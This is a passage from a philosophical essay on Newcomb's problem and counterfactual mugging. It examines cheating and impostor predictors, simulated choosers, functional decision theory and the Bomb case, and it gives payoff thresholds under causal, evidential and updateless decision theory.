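Price and Liu challenge the notion of cause that CDT relies on, but McKay's suspicion doesn't depend on anything so controversial. An author can legitimately stipulate that nobody opens the box between Monday and Tuesday, which is a plain fact about the room. Price and Liu may be right that the author can't also stipulate which notion of cause ought to guide the player. A player who takes one box only because she fears a trapdoor will change her mind when shown that there isn't one, but a player persuaded by Price and Liu won't.

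### Safeguards against a cheat

To cheat, someone must learn the player's choice and then reach the money before the player does. Nozick described a version that makes the second step difficult, in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and somebody has been staring into it for a week. He was answering a physicist who had suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until the player opened it. The same arrangement would expose a trapdoor if the watcher is honest and keeps watching until the box is open. A participant in the discussion of the magician proposed a simpler check, in which the player's friend looks in the boxes before the choice and writes down what is there.

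A player could also keep her choice secret by writing it down in private and sealing it in an envelope. A friend then opens the opaque box in front of witnesses and records what it holds before the player opens the envelope. A conjuror who can move money unseen would not know whether to fill the box unless he could also read the envelope.

These safeguards have to be very good for CDT to recommend taking both boxes as usual. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the supposed predictor will try to cheat, CDT recommends both boxes only if she expects the safeguards to stop more than 499 in 500 attempts.

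The participant who suggested the friend's written record thought it would make far fewer people take both boxes. It should have the opposite effect on people who follow CDT, because it removes their only reason to leave the $1,000. Another participant asked how a street magician could predict anything without cheating. If he can't, he will do no better than guessing, and both EDT and CDT will recommend taking both boxes. If he keeps being right, he has some way of predicting, and the two theories disagree as usual.

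Watching the box does not prevent every trick. A hypnotist might fill or empty the box first, then make each player choose accordingly. The watcher would see nothing wrong, and the hypnotist's record would be excellent. Because the box's contents influence the choice, CDT recommends taking both boxes if the player can, while EDT treats the hypnotist's success like any other predictor's.

### The Meta-Newcomb problem

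In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001), the chance of cheating depends on what the player expects to do, unlike in the cases so far. Box A holds a sure $1,000, and box B is opaque. Predictor, a being with an excellent record, decides whether B contains $1 million. Either he has already made his move by predicting the player's choice in the standard way, or he will wait to see what she takes and put the million in B only if she takes B alone. He moves first in about half of cases.

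If this is all she knows, then according to CDT she should take only box B, because the chance that Predictor is waiting is one half, far above one in a thousand.

Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both Predictor and the player. The Metapredictor tells the player that either she will take both boxes and Predictor will move after her, or she will take only B and Predictor has already moved.

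This is an easy choice for an EDT agent. If she takes both boxes, Predictor will see it and leave B empty, so she gets $1,000. If she takes only B, he has probably foreseen it and she gets the million.

A CDT agent who trusts the Metapredictor finds that each decision gives her a reason to reverse it:

1. She expects to take both boxes, and infers that Predictor is waiting to see what she does.
2. Her choice would then determine what is in B, so she should take only B.
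3. She now expects to take only B, and infers that Predictor has already moved.
4. Her choice can then no longer affect B, so she should take both boxes, which returns her to the first step.

Let x be the probability she gives to taking both boxes. If she trusts the Metapredictor completely, x is also the probability that Predictor is waiting. By the rule for cheats, CDT then favours taking only B when x is above 0.001 and taking both when x is below it. If she keeps adjusting her expectations, x might settle at exactly 0.001. She would then be nearly certain that she will take only B, but CDT would give her no reason to prefer it. Neal discusses a different problem in which CDT's advice changes with the agent's expectations, and argues that reasonable ways of resolving the instability there lead to a sensible decision.

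The circle also requires her to trust the Metapredictor almost completely, though Bostrom does not say how much. Suppose she thinks its statement is only 99 per cent likely to be true, whichever choice she makes. Even if she is sure she will take only B, she must then allow a 1 per cent chance that Predictor is waiting for her choice. That chance makes taking only B worth an extra $10,000 in expectation, more than the $1,000 she gives up, so CDT recommends B alone whatever she expects to do. With the standard sums, CDT's advice undermines itself only if she trusts the Metapredictor more than 99.9 per cent.

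A cheat with limited powers can produce the same instability. Suppose a predictor is 99 per cent accurate and has a 5 per cent chance of having an accomplice, who can slip a million into an empty box when a player takes only that box but can never take money out. A CDT agent who is sure she will take one box thinks that box is almost certainly full already. The accomplice's possible help is then worth only $500 to her in expectation, so she should take both. Once she is sure she will take both, she thinks the box is almost certainly empty. The possible help is then worth $49,500, so she should take one.

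If the accomplice can only remove money, the agent has the opposite difficulty. Whether she expects to take one box or both, that expectation gives her a reason to do so.

### Thresholds by type of fraud

These thresholds assume the standard sums and a genuine predictor who is 99 per cent reliable. In the first six rows, the player suspects only the named fraud and otherwise expects a genuine predictor.

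| Suspected fraud | Theory | Threshold | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor, who ignores the choice | EDT and UDT | 99.9% chance of an impostor | One box below it, both above |
| Impostor, who ignores the choice | CDT | None | Both boxes |
| Contrarian, who rewards predicted two-boxers | EDT and UDT | 49.95% chance of a contrarian | One box below it, both above |
| Contrarian, who rewards predicted two-boxers | CDT | None | Both boxes |
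| Cheat, who rewards one-boxers after the choice | EDT and UDT | None | One box |
| Cheat, who rewards one-boxers after the choice | CDT | 0.1% chance of a cheat | Both boxes below it, one above |
| Order of moves tied to the choice by a Metapredictor | EDT and UDT | None | One box |
| Order of moves tied to the choice by a Metapredictor | CDT | 99.9% trust in the Metapredictor | One box below it, no stable advice above |

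## Predictors that simulate the chooser

A predictor might scan the chooser, run a detailed simulation of her thinking, and fill the opaque box according to what the simulation decides. If the simulation is conscious, there are two choosers, and only one faces real boxes. CDT may then recommend taking one box even though nobody cheats. The predictor's honesty is also in doubt, because it tells both choosers the same things.

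### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

Neal thinks that sorting people into categories can produce only fairly good predictions. To reach an accuracy of 0.9999, the predictor would have to use details of a brain unlike any it had seen, so other people's past choices would be little help. Small accidents, such as a certain memory coming back or a pencil breaking during a calculation, also sway some people. Neal concludes that the predictor would need to simulate the person's thoughts and the room around her.

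Neal doubts that anyone could simulate the participant perfectly. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing the original, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be accurate enough. He guesses that it is possible in principle to create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal regards its choice as a different problem.

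The claim that an accurate simulation of the chooser would be conscious assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulation has thoughts like the chooser's, and she cannot tell from her thoughts whether she is the chooser or the simulation.

### Why CDT then recommends one box

Neal assumes that the chooser knows the predictor uses a simulation, and that she wants the real participant to win as much as possible even if she turns out to be the simulation. The argument then goes as follows:

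1. She cannot tell which chooser she is, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half.
2. If she is real, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking one box costs her $1,000.
3. If she is the simulation, the predictor has yet to fill the real box and will do whatever her choice dictates. Taking one box adds $1,000,000 to the real participant's winnings.

The table gives the real participant's winnings in each case.

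| | She is real, and the simulation took one box | She is real, and the simulation took both | She is the simulation, and the real chooser takes one box | She is the simulation, and the real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

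Two-boxing no longer dominates if the chooser is equally likely to be the real person or the predictor's simulation, because the simulation's choice determines what goes in the opaque box. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy, R. Under EDT, the gain is $999,000 × R, which is about twice as much when R is close to 1, because the calculation also includes the probability that the other chooser, real or simulated, makes the same choice.

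If a chooser suspects that she is the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box as long as she thinks the probability is above 1 in 1,001. The threshold is almost the same for a predictor that might be cheating, because in both cases she might be choosing before the money is placed. If a predictor that uses simulations would give her an even chance of being one, CDT recommends one box even if she thinks it only 0.2 per cent likely that this predictor uses them.

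Doubts about functionalism work in the same way. Some philosophers think that a perfect simulation could be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If the simulation were a zombie, anyone with experiences would know that she was real, and Neal would advise her to take both boxes, as with prediction by categories. But if she knows that the predictor uses a simulation, CDT recommends this only if she is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the simulation is not conscious.

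The simulation argument also requires the simulated chooser to care what the real one wins. If she doesn't, she should decide as though she were real, and EDT and CDT disagree as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would not care about her own future either. This doesn't seem to follow, because the simulation will never become the real chooser, whereas I will become my future self. However, the simulation argument requires only a little concern. At even odds of being real or simulated, CDT recommends one box if the simulated chooser values a dollar for the real one at more than a tenth of a cent.

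In the comments on *Omega lies*, a LessWrong post about predictors that simulate the chooser, one reader pointed out that a chooser who expects the predictor to switch her off once she answers might try to withhold the answer. Another asked how a CDT agent is supposed to recognise copies of herself, why a simulation should count when other kinds of prediction don't, and whether an imprecise or encrypted simulation would count. Neal avoids this difficulty by stipulating a good simulation, but a chooser who had to work out the probability for herself could not avoid it.

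Neal mentions but sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, though he says it would be a major concern in practice. That possibility alone would not change the advice, since neither choice would then earn anything.

Whether this still counts as Newcomb's problem is debatable, because the chooser no longer knows that the predictor has filled the box. Neal accepts either answer. If it doesn't count, he thinks no Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is possible. If it does, EDT and CDT agree on what to choose. Either way, the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is almost never wrong doesn't support EDT over CDT.

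### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three, with random variations, and follow the majority. Suppose all three simulated choosers are certain to take one box. None of them can affect the prediction, because the other two would outvote her. Each chooser has a one in four chance of being real, so CDT tells her to take both boxes and perhaps gain $1,000. But if they all do that, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

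Neal's solution is for every chooser to randomise, taking one box with probability p. A simulated chooser's vote matters only if the other two split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret either result of the draw. If p were slightly higher or lower, she would have a reason to move it back toward that value. The real participant wins $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than by always taking one box. Neal admits that this gain is underwhelming, but the result counts against the idea that the real and simulated choosers are a single person who must always make the same choice.

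The formula also allows a much worse stable outcome, in which p is zero and the real participant gets $1,000. No single vote matters in this case either, and CDT gives each chooser a reason to keep taking both boxes. A UDT agent avoids this outcome because it compares whole policies.

### What the predictor tells the simulation

*Omega lies* points out that an Omega that predicts by simulation makes false statements to the simulated chooser. It tells her that it has already decided whether to fill the box, when it is still waiting for her choice. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 if a coin lands tails, and pays out on heads if it predicts that the person would have handed over the $100 on tails. When the real coin lands heads, Omega tells the simulated chooser that it landed tails. The prediction is useful only because the simulated chooser believes these statements.

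One commenter proposed having the predictor tell the chooser that either the chooser is being simulated, or the situation is real and the predictor has already predicted the choice. This is true whether the chooser who hears it is simulated or real. The commenter thought the problem would stay essentially the same, but the statement alerts a CDT agent that it may be in a simulation, which is the possibility that makes one-boxing attractive to it.

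Another commenter defended the statement about the coin by arguing that the simulated world has its own coin, which did land tails, and that Omega is talking about that one. That might clear Omega of lying, but the chooser needs to know about the coin that decides whether real money changes hands.

Several others doubted that Omega needs a simulation. A programmer can see that a complicated piece of code will always return 42 without working through its loops, and anyone can predict that a novice will lose to a chess grandmaster. These predictions are easy because most of the details don't affect the result. A commenter replied that choosing between one box and two takes a lot of thought and that people are more evenly divided, so a very accurate model would have to include most of what separates one-boxers from two-boxers. This supports Neal's view of near-perfect prediction but leaves room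 for moderately good predictors that don't simulate anyone, and so don't lie to anyone. They may still estimate what the chooser would do if she believed something false, but they can do this without deceiving her.

In a further reply, a commenter imagined a truthful predictor with published accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. The commenter asked whether the case becomes the original problem as those accuracies approach certainty, making the lies irrelevant. Under EDT it does, because only the accuracies matter. Under CDT the prediction method matters too, because a chooser who might be a simulation has a reason to take one box that she would otherwise lack.

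If Neal is right, a near-perfect predictor can't say without qualification that the box is already filled or empty and be truthful to everyone who hears it. If it were known never to deceive any conscious being, it would have to tell the simulation something else, so a chooser who heard the unqualified statement would know that she was real. The simulation would also be a worse guide to her choice, because it had heard a different statement.

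### False observations

*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a related worry about a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin. Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, but the digit could not have been different, and a capable agent can calculate it. To make the agent believe the wrong value, Omega would have to falsify that calculation, then any other calculation that could expose the error, and so on through much of mathematics.

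Omega could instead falsify only the most obvious calculations. The post objects that Omega's verdict would then depend on how the agent does arithmetic. If two agents would make the same choices but Omega alters one's method of calculation and overlooks the other's, it might reward only one of them. The post also calls it unreasonable to expect an agent to choose a policy that works well even after somebody has tampered with its beliefs. For example, few people could plan for a predictor that rewarded them according to what they would do if convinced that the moon was about to hit the earth.

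A reader replied with a case that involves no false observations. Suppose nobody can yet calculate whether the ten-billionth digit of π is odd, but everybody will be able to later. Omega now estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once the digit is known, if it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, the agent decides whether to pay the $1. As far as anyone could tell when Omega made its estimate, the agent might really face that choice, and the best policy is to pay.

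The example shows that this kind of problem doesn't require deception, but the example works only because Omega makes its forecast before learning the digit. A predictor that already knew the digit would have to predict what the agent would do in a situation the predictor knew to be impossible.

### Boxes the chooser can see into

False observations matter most in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the chooser sees whether the million is there before she chooses. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes in this version, since she learns nothing new about the contents from her choice.

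Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends taking one box. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a function and asks which output would have the best results, given that it would be the same everywhere the function is computed, including in a simulation of her. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending the theory, concedes that a full specification of FDT still needs an account of what would follow if a function had a different output, and of when two processes are similar enough to count as computing the same function.

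The predictor's method therefore matters to an FDT agent. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nothing in this method resembles the chooser's reasoning, so he expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes, even though its supporters wanted a theory that recommends taking one. Several commenters accepted this recommendation as correct.

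Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls FDT's advice to take only the right-hand box "insane" when the boxes are transparent. He argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whatever the chooser sees in that box, she leaves with $1,000 more by taking both. He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, since they more often find the million, but he thinks the theories should be compared by how well agents do in a given situation, however they got into it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

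If the predictor uses a conscious simulation, the money the chooser sees may be simulated. Suppose the predictor always shows the simulation a full box and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. A chooser who sees the million might be the simulation, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking only that box if she cares about the real participant. If she sees an empty box, she must be real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

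A commenter similarly suggested to Schwarz that the "you" in these stories may be a hypothetical version of yourself. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. That is a good answer if the predictor only reasons about him, but he could not be so sure if it might have created a conscious copy of him.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's case Bomb, the chooser faces two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note telling her that it had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or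 any future prediction.

CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her decision procedure had produced "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, and she would have found no bomb and saved $100. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

Defenders judge the choice as a policy set before the prediction. Taking Left then has one chance in 10^24 of death, while taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10^26. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* stresses that people who would take Left almost never meet the bomb. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, compared the objection to a gambler's complaint that a very good bet was irrational because it lost. Another commenter,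 Vaniver, compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

But the gambler and the passengers decided before they knew the result. The chooser in Bomb knows it and can still escape for $100. A passenger in that position would be foolish to stay on the plane.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to explain why anyone would take Left. It suggests that people should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Somebody who sees the bomb and takes Left is then keeping her earlier commitment, even if the act is irrational. This doesn't change MacAskill's verdict on the act, but it clarifies the disagreement. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly treats such cases as a version of the old debate about whether to pay a blackmailer.

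A different defence is that she does not know she will burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) points out that the simulation sees everything relevant that she sees, so she may be the simulation. It compares her to somebody who wakes in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss, and cannot tell how the coin landed.

One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the Bomb case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. A chooser who sees a bomb then knows that she is real and that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulation sees a bomb too, the chooser can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A purely selfish chooser would still take Right, since a simulation gains nothing from either choice. The commenter noted that UDT cannot represent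 this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

If she does care about the real person, CDT in this second case recommends whichever box she expects to take. If she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real chooser both see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being real, and risking death to save $100 would be absurd. If she expects to take Left, a real chooser like her would almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Switching to Right would then make the predictor put a bomb in Left, which the real person was going to take.

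This defence fails if the predictor analyses her brain without creating a conscious simulation, as a commenter on *Critiques of FDT* pointed out. *Reframing* drops the simulation from its own version of Bomb because the story doesn't need one. FDT still recommends Left in that version, so its defenders have to rely on the argument about policies.

### If the note may be false

One reader of MacAskill's post advised ignoring the predictor's note, because a "helpful" predictor need not be honest. Another replied that the note wasn't essential, since the chooser could see the bomb equally well through glass windows. The note matters if Left is closed and the chooser has no other evidence of what is inside.

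Suppose the predictor forecasts what she would do on reading such a note, and when it predicts Left, it writes "Right" by mistake one time in a million. If she takes Left, this mistake is 10^18 times more likely than a wrong prediction, so Left is almost certainly empty. EDT therefore recommends Left, although it recommended Right when she could see the bomb. CDT recommends Left only if she was already almost certain to take it. If she thought she was equally likely to take either box, the note is almost certainly true, so CDT recommends Right.

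Announcing a prediction can also make it wrong, because someone might resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT* calculated that a predictor with this error rate could leave such a person a truthful note less than once in a trillion trillion meetings. A predictor can't always leave a truthful note and also be reliable about every kind of chooser. *Reframing* avoids this problem by having Omega predict only what the chooser would do if she saw a bomb.

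A chooser who doubts the note has even more reason to doubt the error rate, since nobody could have checked a trillion trillion predictions. An impostor might put a bomb in Left for everybody and leave the same note. If she values her life at $10 million, UDT recommends Left only if the chance of such an impostor, judged beforehand, is below 1 in 100,000. With the closed box, EDT switches from Left to Right once that chance exceeds about 1 in 100 billion, because a genuine predictor would very rarely leave this note for someone who takes Left.

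*Reframing* acknowledges that anyone who really met this situation should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone crazy, but it treats her beliefs as fixed by the story. The same commenter on *Critiques of FDT* thought that without this stipulation, even a tiny uncertainty about the set-up would almost always make Right the better choice. That seems correct under all the theories considered here, since a life is at stake and the alternative saves only $100.

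## Impostors in counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. Omega, the predictor, says that a fair coin has just landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay on tails. A swindler has a much more obvious reason to pose as the predictor here than in Newcomb's problem, because here the supposed predictor asks for money instead of offering it.

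Nesov compared the two policies as they looked before the toss. A policy of refusing brings nothing either way. A policy of paying has an expected gain of

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

But by the time Omega asks, the coin has landed tails and the player can no longer win the $10,000. Nesov told a reader that the aim was to construct a case in which the correct decision looks like losing.

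Several stipulations remove the easier reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so you cannot pay in the hope of a better result next time. The coin would have landed tails in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other versions of you collect the prize. You had no warning, so you could not have signed a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also stipulated that Omega is absolutely honest and does not twist words.

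### Who pays and who refuses

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, and an agent who always refuses loses nothing to impostors. Paying causes nothing except the loss of $100, and someone who already knows that the coin landed tails cannot treat paying as evidence of a prize. This is true even if she is certain that Omega is genuine, so no level of trust would make either theory recommend paying, unless she thinks she may be Omega's simulation.

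UDT recommends paying because it evaluates the policy from the agent's prior, where heads and tails are equally likely. One commenter, MBlume, argued for this informally with a case in which the coin lands heads and Omega apologises, explaining that you would have received $10,000 if you had been willing to pay on tails. You would wish you had been that sort of person. MBlume concluded that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y happens.

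Others replied that a commitment helps only if it is made before the toss. One of them would commit now to paying in future games, but if Omega appeared before the commitment was in place, would pay only if there was more than a 2 per cent chance of another such game. That figure is the $100 payment divided by the $4,950 that each later game is worth to a payer. A CDT agent can reason this way too, provided that paying today would make her more likely to pay later. The reasoning does not apply to Nesov's case, where Omega never returns.

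So the people in danger from impostors are those who follow UDT and those who have bound themselves in advance to act as it recommends.

### Why imposture is easier here

A commenter on Nesov's post introduced himself as Omega, said he had tossed a coin and it had landed tails, and continued, "I'm gonna have to ask each of you to give me $100." The rest of his comment followed Nesov's text almost word for word. One reader replied, "I don't believe you," and another answered that the commenter had forgotten to add that readers had sufficient reason to believe everything he said.

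A swindler posing as the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to set out two boxes and put a real $1,000 in one of them. The player may miss a chance to win money, but she loses none of her own. In counterfactual mugging, the impostor doesn't have to provide any money, and the victim pays him with hers.

A false Newcomb predictor also risks exposure every time. A player who takes only the opaque box and finds it empty knows at once that the prediction was wrong or that nobody made one. An impostor in counterfactual mugging doesn't run this risk. The person he asks sees only the losing branch, in which a genuine Omega and a swindler both take $100 and leave. The promise concerned a toss that is already over, so she never finds out whether it was sincere, and an impostor could visit a thousand people without any of them catching him in a broken promise.

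### The one per cent threshold

Suppose that, before meeting anybody, a UDT agent expects *n* genuine requests and *f* false ones that look just the same. Because a genuine Omega's coin is fair, she should also expect *n* occasions on which it lands heads. If her policy is to pay, she receives $10,000 on each of those occasions and loses $100 on every request, true or false. Paying is the better policy when

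$10,000 × n > $100 × (n + f),

and so when n/(n + f) > 1/100. More than 1 per cent of the requests must be genuine, which means fewer than 99 false requests for each genuine one.

This threshold is not especially demanding. In Newcomb's problem, with a prize 100 times the sure sum and a predictor who is 99 per cent reliable, about the same share of claimants must be genuine for EDT to recommend one-boxing. The two problems differ in how many impostors they are likely to produce.

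A commenter on Nesov's post reached the same figure by comparing an expected payoff of $5,000 with an expected cost of $50, and concluded that you should commit to paying if the chance that Omega is both right and trustworthy is at least 0.01. But the $50 is correct only if an impostor, like Omega, asks for money half the time. A swindler has no reason to toss a coin and will ask everyone he visits. If *g* is the number of visits from a genuine Omega and *s* the number from swindlers, paying is worthwhile when $4,950 × g is more than $100 × s, so nearly 2 per cent of visits must be genuine. The two figures agree because Omega asks only half the people it visits, so a request for money is mild evidence of fraud and halves the odds that the visitor is genuine.

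*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a later LessWrong discussion, questions whether a UDT agent can use such evidence. The agent comes to believe Omega only after it appears, but she is supposed to judge policies from a prior she held before then. If she may take Omega's appearance into account, why not also the fact that the coin landed tails?

The answer depends on which possibilities her policy can affect. Her policy is either to pay or to refuse when a visitor with certain credentials asks for $100. If no such visitor comes and nobody predicts how she would answer one, both policies give her the same result, so she can leave that possibility out of the comparison. She still has to include the case in which a genuine Omega's coin lands heads, because Omega's prediction of her answer then determines whether she gets $10,000. She can therefore give weight to good credentials,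 which few impostors could produce, without ignoring the heads case.

One participant in that discussion thought such questions were beside the point, because Nesov included the clause about trustworthiness to exclude other situations. If the agent's prior still makes those situations relevant, the participant argued, the author should change the thought experiment. As with Newcomb's problem, that is fair for comparing theories, but an agent choosing her own policy has to take possible impostors into account.

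### A predictor who makes mistakes

Let r1 and r2 now be the probabilities that a genuine Omega is right about someone who would pay and about someone who would refuse. When the coin lands heads, a payer receives the prize with probability r1 and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − r2. Adopting the policy of paying therefore raises the chance of the prize by r1 + r2 − 1, the same measure of skill that matters in Newcomb's problem. If *t* is the share of requests that are genuine, paying is the better policy when

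t × (r1 + r2 − 1) > 1/100.

The table assumes that Omega is equally reliable about both kinds of people.

| Reliability of a genuine Omega | Share of requests that must be genuine | False requests per genuine one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1.02% | 97 |
| 0.9 | 1.25% | 79 |
| 0.75 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.51 | 50% | 1 |

At a reliability of 0.505 or less, paying is never the better policy, even if there are no impostors. In the discussion of *Precommitting to paying Omega* (2009), a participant noted that an Omega that was only 50.1 per cent accurate would still be worth paying, given suitable payoffs. If Omega asked for $100, the prize would have to be more than $50,000.

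The same participant added that the prediction method must be one that nobody can fool. If Omega only reads what people have written online about counterfactual mugging, the best plan is to write that you would pay, and then refuse if it asks. A commenter on Nesov's post gave much the same advice for dealing with what he called a "wannabe Omega". Such a predictor would be genuine, and might have a good record, since most people mean what they write. But its prediction about you would depend on what you had written, not on what you would do, so you would have no reason to pay.

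*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although the game involves no stranger making claims to the player. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to her opponent, who then estimates the probability that it is high. She loses nothing if her opponent is sure it is low, 25 cents if the estimate is one half, and $1 if her opponent is sure it is high. If she would always show a low card, an opponent who knows how she plays will know that a hidden card is high, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time. When she holds a low card, she therefore accepts a 25-cent loss that she could avoid by showing it, because hiding low cards gives her a better result when the card is high.

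Alice still has to trust that her opponent can predict her strategy. Suppose he can with probability *s*, and otherwise says "one half" whenever she hides her card. Showing low cards then costs her ½ × (0.25 + 0.75*s*) dollars on average, and never showing them costs 0.25, so hiding is better only if *s* is above one third. But unlike somebody whom Omega stops in the street, Alice knows the rules before she draws and can learn about her opponent's skill by playing again.

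### How a policy of paying attracts impostors

So far we have treated *f*, the number of false requests, as fixed. In practice it depends on the policy, because a swindler gains $100 each time he visits someone who always pays and nothing from people who always refuse. If a visit costs him $1 in time and travel, asking strangers at random is profitable if more than one in a hundred of them would pay. If he can ask by email, it is profitable even if almost none of them would.

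Suppose hardly anybody pays, and only nine false requests arrive for each genuine one. An agent considering UDT calculates that for each genuine request she would lose $1,000 to the ten people asking and gain $10,000 on heads, a profit of $9,000. She starts paying, people hear about it, and soon 200 false requests arrive for each genuine one. She now loses $20,100 for every $10,000 she gains, and would have done better to refuse everybody.

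Her mistake was to judge paying by the number of impostors who come when people refuse. UDT compares policies by what would happen under each, including who would turn up, so a policy of paying should be judged with the 200 false requests it brings about. An agent whose policy nobody can discover is in a better position, but strangers who ask for money soon learn who gives it, and swindlers can share lists of people who pay.

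There is no obvious limit to this, because swindlers who pose as Omega hardly compete with each other until the victim runs out of money. Her reasons for paying the first apply equally to the second. Nesov's stipulation that Omega visits only once would help if she knew that there was just one Omega, since she could then pay once and refuse ever after. But the first visitor would probably be a swindler, and paying him would use up her one payment.

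Blackmail also involves demands that depend on the victim's policy, since a reputation for giving in invites threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) holds that an agent who chooses among policies finds the best action in a problem it calls counterfactual blackmail. A UDT agent can therefore consistently pay Omega and refuse a blackmailer, if a policy of paying Omega brings her prizes and a policy of refusing blackmailers spares her threats. Impostors make counterfactual mugging a mixture of the two problems, because a policy of paying can both bring prizes from Omega and invite demands from impostors.

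At these stakes, a UDT agent will pay somebody she thinks is 98 per cent likely to be a fraud, so an impostor need not be convincing. Victims of real fraud also often pay despite their doubts, though hardly because they have calculated an expected value. Macquarie University's *Please explain why do people fall for implausible scams* concludes that victims don't have to believe a scam completely. It reports that many victims of romance scams remain suspicious throughout, ask for proof and notice warning signs, yet keep sending money, usually in small sums that grow.

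### Paying only on good evidence

A commenter on Nesov's post objected that someone with a significant chance of mistaking a con man for Omega will lose on average by being disposed to pay. Someone replied that the case for paying holds only if you are absolutely sure that Omega is trustworthy. This concedes too much, since 1 per cent confidence can be enough to justify paying. The person replying also suggested that doubt explains much of the intuition that one should refuse, because readers who are told to believe Omega still react as they would to a stranger with such a story. That may be true of many readers, though followers of CDT and EDT refuse even when they have no doubt about Omega.

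Nesov answered worries about other beings by saying that you commit yourself to giving $100 only in the exact situation he described, not "to anyone who asks". Omega's honesty is part of that situation, so the commitment did not oblige anyone to pay the man who posed as Omega in the comments.

This is a good defence of UDT as a theory, but to keep a commitment to pay only the real Omega, people must be able to recognise it. Another reader asked how to verify that Omega is not "a drunk in a bar". In practice, the policy has to specify what evidence one needs before paying.

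Suppose she adopts a test that 90 per cent of genuine requests would pass and only 1 per cent of false ones. With 200 false requests for each genuine one, paying everybody loses $10,100 per genuine request. Paying only those who pass the test gains 0.9 × $9,900, or $8,910, and loses $200 to the two impostors who pass, for a net gain of $8,710. This policy would break even at 8,910 false requests for each genuine one. Impostors who know they would fail have no reason to visit her, so there should also be fewer of them.

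An agent who wants to pay Omega but not impostors needs a test that a genuine Omega would pass when it asks for money. If she insists on proof that Omega would not supply on tails, Omega will predict her refusal and give her nothing on heads. Demanding perfect proof may therefore be no better than refusing everybody. The test must also be hard to fake, so a fluent speech or an impressive appearance is not enough.

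The most useful evidence would come from the heads branch, which she cannot see. If Omega is genuine, about half of the willing payers it visits should have received $10,000. If it has visited 20 of her friends, all of whom would have paid, there is only about a one in a million chance that a fair coin would lead it to ask every one for $100. If she trusts friends who say they received the prize, she has some reason to believe the prize is real. She would still need to know that people who would have refused got nothing on heads. Otherwise her visitor might be handing out and collecting money at random, and she could keep her $100 without affecting her chances of the prize.

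In another reader's everyday version, ordinary circumstances supply the evidence. You come home to find your neighbours outside your house and a prize company's van driving away. Your friend Bob says the company had two $100 tickets left, one of them worth $10,000, and he bought one for you while you were out. He picked the wrong one and would like his $100 back. Most people would believe Bob, because they know him and the neighbours saw the van. But another commenter pointed out that the case lacks an essential feature of the original, because nothing indicates that Bob would have withheld the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him.

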